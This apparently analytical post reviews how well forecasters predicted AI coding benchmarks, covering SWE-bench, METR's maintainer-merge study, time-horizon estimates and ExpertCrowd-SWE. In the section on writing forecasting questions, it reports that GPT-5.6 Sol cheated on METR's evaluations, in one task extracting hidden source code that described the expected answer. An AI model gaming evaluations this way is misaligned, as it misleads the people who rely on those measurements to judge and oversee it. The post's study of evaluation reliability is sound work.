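In July 2025, a commenter on wingspan's post about AI 2027 asked whether benchmark scores usually rise smoothly or stay flat and then jump. Aaron Staley replied by pointing to Claude Sonnet's scores, which had risen in an almost straight line. Within a year, scores had clearly followed the other pattern, staying near 81% over the winter and then jumping with Mythos Preview.

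The way companies ran their own tests does not fully explain the plateau. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team gave every model the same prompt, and Willison noted that Opus 4.5 still beat its successor by about a percentage point.

If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 31 December 2025, 14 weeks earlier than it did, the Harvard students' forecast of 94.2% would have been almost perfect instead of one of the worst in the table. The survey's median would have been six points too low, and the five early Metaculus forecasters, who were in fact nearly right, would have been 14 points too low. A ranking that changes this much with one release date is weak evidence of who understood AI progress best. wingspan made a similar point in 2025, writing that a one-month delay for marketing reasons could completely change how a near-term forecast looked.

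Jumps in the top score mainly add noise to forecasts, but they also bias them slightly upward. Forecasters often fit a trend to the models that set new records, so the trend describes scores on the days those models came out. Between releases, the trend keeps rising while the top score stays flat. A fixed forecast date usually falls between releases, so the actual score is likely to be a little below the trend. The jumps in the second half of 2025 were at most about four points, so this effect probably accounts for only a point or two of the errors for the end of that year.

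Release timing does not explain every miss. Staley warned that his trend's forecast of 83% for the end of August 2025 depended on a leading agent model coming out around then. The next Sonnet model came out a month later and scored 77.2%, when the trend had reached about 87%. An earlier release would therefore have done little to make AI 2027's forecast for the same summer more accurate.

### Were the forecasters the problem?

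Small groups made the forecasts more scattered, but small size does not bias forecasts in one direction. The survey's median was too high even with hundreds of responses.

The survey's respondents did not overestimate AI progress across the board, although self-selection could create such a bias because most of them expected human-level AI fairly soon. They predicted only about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached by the end of 2025, and only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the result. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did.

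An outdated starting figure explains some of the revenue error but not most of it. The survey's notes gave $4.7 billion, partly based on numbers from August 2024, while the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, also found no evidence that forecasters generally overestimated or underestimated progress on an earlier set of AI questions on Metaculus. It pooled all the questions from a tournament and checked where the results fell within the community's forecast distributions. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, results should be equally likely to fall at any percentile. The analysis used forecasts from the time each question closed, so it is weaker evidence about forecasts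 made a year or more ahead.

### Why did an earlier panel underestimate AI?

The best-known evidence that forecasters underestimate AI comes from a 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts on the risks the tournament covered. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

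Three of those questions were about the language-model benchmarks MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

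| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, while most of the 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench were too high. The difference could come from the forecasters, the period or the benchmarks.

Accuracy depended on who was forecasting. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. In the same tournament, both overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture plants to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

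The timing of the forecasts also mattered, partly because the panel could not update them. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. GPT-4 raised the top score on MMLU the following year. One participant already knew GPT-4's result and skipped the MMLU question for that reason, so the panel lost at least one very well-informed forecast.

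Metaculus users could keep revising their forecasts. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) drew 76 forecasters on Metaculus, and their final community forecast was 95%, compared with a result of 94.8%. The tournament's experts had a median forecast of 80% for 2024. Most of Metaculus's advantage probably came from its users seeing two more years of results, as it did for the Metaculus question on full SWE-bench that closed at the end of 2024.

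Forecasters on MATH also went quickly from too low to slightly too high. In 2021, forecasts that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned from the Hypermind platform predicted a top score of 12.7% by mid-2022. Google's Minerva model then raised the top score from about 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that his own forecast, made just after that jump, slightly overestimated the June 2023 score, which was 69.6%. The Metaculus community's forecast was a little higher than his.

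In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters saw only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt thinks they too had failed to predict Minerva, while the experts may have heard about its result in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round, but not enough.

Forecasts for QuALITY missed in both directions. Lifland, the AI 2027 co-author, asked Metaculus about the benchmark's hard subset under his username, elifland (2022), in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score*. The 36 community forecasters predicted 80.6 and the result was 69.7, so they were about 11 points too high, while the tournament panel was too low on QuALITY. The two questions may not have counted the same results, so this is only suggestive evidence that the errors differed because of who was forecasting.

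A more recent panel was also too cautious about coding. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the top score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Their median forecast was 14%, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Shortly after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the experts had not expected until 2030.

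That miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

The AI Digest survey is the best way to separate the explanations because largely the same people forecast different benchmarks in the same weeks. They overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points and underestimated the Cybench score by 20. Their general outlook and the date cannot explain errors in opposite directions, so the benchmark must have mattered.

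These benchmarks may have differed most in their recent history. Forecasts were too low on MATH before Minerva and on FrontierMath before o3, when scores had barely moved. Right after those two models raised scores sharply, some forecasts were too high. On SWE-bench Verified, most forecasts were too high after the steep rise of 2024, and the Manifold traders were too cautious after the slow progress of 2025. Two exceptions are Ren and Khoja, who made their confident forecast at the end of that slow year, and the tournament superforecasters, who remained too low on MATH after Minerva.

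The survey respondents expected progress to slow rather than simply extending the latest trend. In late 2024, scores on Verified rose by 1.63 in log-odds in just over four months. Continuing at that pace would have taken scores above 99% by the end of 2025. The median respondent starting from o3 expected less than a quarter of that pace.

Extending the current trend would have overestimated the SWE-bench score at the end of 2024 by about 18 points, more than twice the survey's error. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did no better than an algorithm that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the tournament's questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, where this method works well.

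## What do these forecasts say about real coding ability?

A forecast of a SWE-bench score predicts only how many patches will pass the tests. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. The share they would merge was about 24 percentage points below the test score, a gap larger than the error in any of the main score forecasts. Yet the survey respondents who overestimated SWE-bench scores also expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Time horizons have no ceiling at 100%, but they are hard to measure and also depend on automatic grading.

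### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that METR took from Epoch AI's test runs of five models. The oldest model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

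The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they normally would, except that they could not run the project's automatic checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. It counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers look at failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid fix for only one issue.

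Maintainers don't always agree about which patches are good enough to merge. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate got an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the adjusted test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, so the adjusted gap is around 43% of passing patches, which METR describes as roughly half.

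Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Most of the extra passing patches had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in this area.

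METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. Better prompts might also have prevented many rejections. The sample was small, and the gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR tested no model newer than Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could differ for 2026 models.

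The study still shows how a correct forecast can mislead. METR did not test Claude Opus 4.5, but suppose maintainers would have rejected 43% of its passing patches. Its score of 80.9% would then correspond to a merge rate of about 46%. Someone who had forecast the score exactly, but took it as the share of issues an agent could resolve without help, would have overestimated that share by 35 points. By comparison, the survey's forecast of the score was off by seven points.

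It is less clear whether usefulness also improves more slowly than the score. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference is too uncertain to justify correcting forecasts of the pace of improvement.

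### Why did revenue beat the forecasts?

High SWE-bench scores had already misled people about how useful AI tools were in early 2025. In a randomized trial METR ran then, open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The result surprised METR, partly because the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

By contrast, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was nearly twice what the survey's median respondent expected. The contrast is milder for AI 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, while the scenario's SWE-bench forecast was about ten points too high.

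The way people use coding agents may explain part of the contrast. A customer can read a patch, ask for changes and try again, which METR's study did not allow. An agent can still be worth paying for if its second draft is good, even if a maintainer would often reject the first. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The top single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only about two points over the same period.

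Revenue is also an imperfect measure of coding ability. The total includes chat subscriptions and other products, and sales can grow because more companies hear about a tool or budget for it. But anyone who concluded from the missed SWE-bench forecast that AI was becoming useful more slowly than expected would have been wrong about demand.

The models look weaker on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. Models can fail such tasks and still bring in high revenue, since customers can pay for help with part of a job.

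### Are time horizons a better target?

In principle, a time horizon can keep rising after a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified has saturated. To estimate it, METR (2026) assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

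Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β = 0.6, which are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. Under the formula, it has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours, so it is far from reliable on a day's work.

Ajeya Cotra's January forecast on Planned Obsolescence shows how hard such a target is to judge. Her median for the longest time horizon reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up.

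Weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided that her forecast was too low. She pointed out on Planned Obsolescence that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's set at least some of the time. She now guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if METR could measure it.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Compared with the 27-hour horizon, Cotra's original median was three hours too low, and her revised guess was at least 73 hours too high.

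However, METR had since added much longer and harder tasks, so the comparison is not exact. Growth from January's record of 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 hours in about a year would mean one doubling every 4.8 months, slower than METR's own figure of 3.6 months. Part of that difference probably comes from the change in tasks. There are also a few weeks left before her deadline.

Even so, the evidence against the January forecast was weaker than it seemed in the spring. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's true time horizon could have been well below the headline estimate of 12 hours.

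AI 2027's record on time horizons also depends on when we check it. The AI Futures Project calculated in early 2026 that 80% horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its April 2025 model. Against the graph it originally published, which contained an error, the ratio was only 0.66.

The same central trajectory leads to an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November, the best public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Unless the new tasks understate the models' ability very badly, the models were therefore behind the trajectory by a factor of more than four after twenty months, though the forecast had been almost exactly on pace after nine.

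### How firm are the estimates?

A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon a lot. METR's older set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions were public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the model may simply be good at that kind of problem.

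Because of the shape of the fitted curve, better performance can also produce a lower estimate. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which extends it further toward long tasks.

METR is also unsure how long the tasks take people. It estimates that four fifths of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The long-run doubling time also stayed at 196 days when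 METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, although some of the oldest models kept their old estimates in that comparison.

This is a good argument for forecasting the doubling time, as the 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey does, instead of the number of hours. But a steady doubling time does not always mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

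Another problem, Cotra argues, is that very long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. A team can split a month-long project into smaller pieces, but one person can't easily hand off parts of a one-hour debugging job. If agents could divide projects the way teams do, a model that consistently handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

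Time horizons share the problem that METR found with SWE-bench, because they also depend on how the work is graded. METR calculated horizons from its merge study twice, once counting patches that passed the tests as successes and once counting patches that maintainers would merge.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
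| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench has few long tasks. METR trusts only the broad conclusion that time horizons are much longer when tests grade the solutions than when maintainers do.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none of the evaluations useful. The 27-hour figure therefore does not mean that a model can take over every kind of work of that length.

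### Converting a SWE-bench score into a time horizon

If scores could be converted into time horizons, we could also use the old SWE-bench forecasts to learn about task length. A forum commenter converted Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% into a 50% horizon of 34 hours, and Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% into one of about 6 hours. The commenter estimated task lengths from the times at which developers had saved their code changes, used the average steepness of METR's curves, and found the horizon that would produce each score.

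The weak point is the ceiling. A simplified version of the calculation, which treats all tasks as equally long, shows how much depends on it. If c is the highest possible score and p the actual one, both written as fractions, then:

growth in horizon = (new odds / old odds)^(1/β), where odds = p / (c − p)

With β = 0.75 and a ceiling of 100%, this roughly reproduces the commenter's growth factor. Lower ceilings give very different growth factors for the same two scores.

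| Assumed ceiling | Growth in horizon from 80.8% to 93.9% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6 times |
| 98% | 8.3 times |
| 95% | 37 times |

The highest score in April 2026 was 93.9%, so nobody could yet rule out a ceiling of 95%. Later scores of up to 97.0% ruled it out. Remembered solutions distort the conversion in the opposite direction, because they raise a model's score without making the model better at long tasks.

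The 34-hour horizon is also an extrapolation far beyond the data, because SWE-bench Verified has hardly any tasks of more than four hours. Many of its tasks fall within the range where Fithian found that length is only weakly related to difficulty for AI. Other forum users noted that the result implied that the horizon was doubling every 24 days, compared with about every four months in METR's data. METR's November estimate of 27 hours, for public models released months later, also suggests that 34 was too high, though the two estimates use different tasks.

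The conversion is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview was a large improvement, but it isn't precise enough to turn a forecast SWE-bench score of 88% or 94% into a forecast of how long an agent can work alone.

### What should forecasters do differently?

A useful forecasting question has to specify the test set, the scaffold and who runs the test. SWE-bench forecasters learned this when a market on a 50% score in 2024 depended on which version of the benchmark counted, and when the forecast for simple scaffolds was more than 20 points too low. Time-horizon questions have the same weakness. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model long after release or not at all, so the "longest reported horizon" partly depends on METR's capacity.

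The rules also have to specify how to score runs in which the model cheats. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on this choice. It detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Two forecasters who agreed about GPT-5.6 Sol's ability could still give very different numbers if only one counted runs with cheating as successes.

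Forecasters should also estimate a range for the ceiling before extending a trend toward it. Models have since scored well above the 83.6% ceiling that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified seemed to imply, so an audit can identify unfair tests without establishing the highest score models can reach.

Some newer benchmarks make the highest achievable score easier to estimate. Vrdoljak, Pigott and colleagues required every grader in ExpertCrowd-SWE to give full marks to the task author's solution and zero to an unchanged repository. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution. These checks show that at least one solution can get full marks on every task, but a grader could still reject valid solutions that nobody tested.

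A single measure is rarely enough, even for one benchmark. ExpertCrowd-SWE ran each model five times on every task, and the results differ a lot depending on how we summarize them.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, with partial credit | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Average of the best run in five | 80.9% | 71.4% |
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | 47 | 36 |
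| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 |

A forecast of the average score alone would not show that Opus 5.5 is better for users who can check several attempts and keep the best, while GPT-6 Astra is better for users who need the same task to succeed every time.

Forecasts outside coding can be more informative. In an August 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviewed ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. She concluded that milestones were arriving, on average, 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was uneven, though. Mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while organizing events and making videos were roughly on track. No AI system had come close to planning a wedding for 100 guests on its own.

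Intervals matter partly because the choice of tasks adds uncertainty that repeated runs don't reveal. Running Opus 5.5 again on the same ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks would move its score by about 1.9 points either way, while using a different but equally reasonable set of 100 tasks could move it by 4.7. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours contains METR's November figure, so her January forecast holds up even if the median proves somewhat low. AI 2027 forecast 85% on SWE-bench without a range, so readers couldn't tell whether a ten-point miss was within the expected error.

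The tasks must also be hard enough to separate models on the target date. By October 2026, four models were within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE. The same four were almost 35 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE, partly because its creators gave partial credit and chose tasks that current models found difficult. On nine of its tasks, even the best model averaged under 50%. On the hardest, which involves adding an export format to a compiler, all seven models scored between 2% and 3%.

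ExpertCrowd-SWE's grading is closer to a maintainer's review than SWE-bench's is. A patch that lacks an essential property can't get full marks, and on some tasks a patch that changes the project's own tests gets zero. These rules lowered the score of about one run in ten. But automatic checks of behavior make up more than 99% of the weight, so the benchmark probably still misses many of the style problems that led maintainers to reject patches in METR's study.

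Between October 2024 and November 2025, the score of Anthropic's best model on SWE-bench Verified rose by 1.48 in log-odds. The same gain on ExpertCrowd-SWE would raise the top average score from 67.3% to about 90% by late 2027. The share of runs with full credit would rise from 26.6% to only about 61%, so that measure would remain a useful target for longer. Scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE may rise faster at first because its creators picked tasks that current models fail, and new models won't necessarily fail the same ones.
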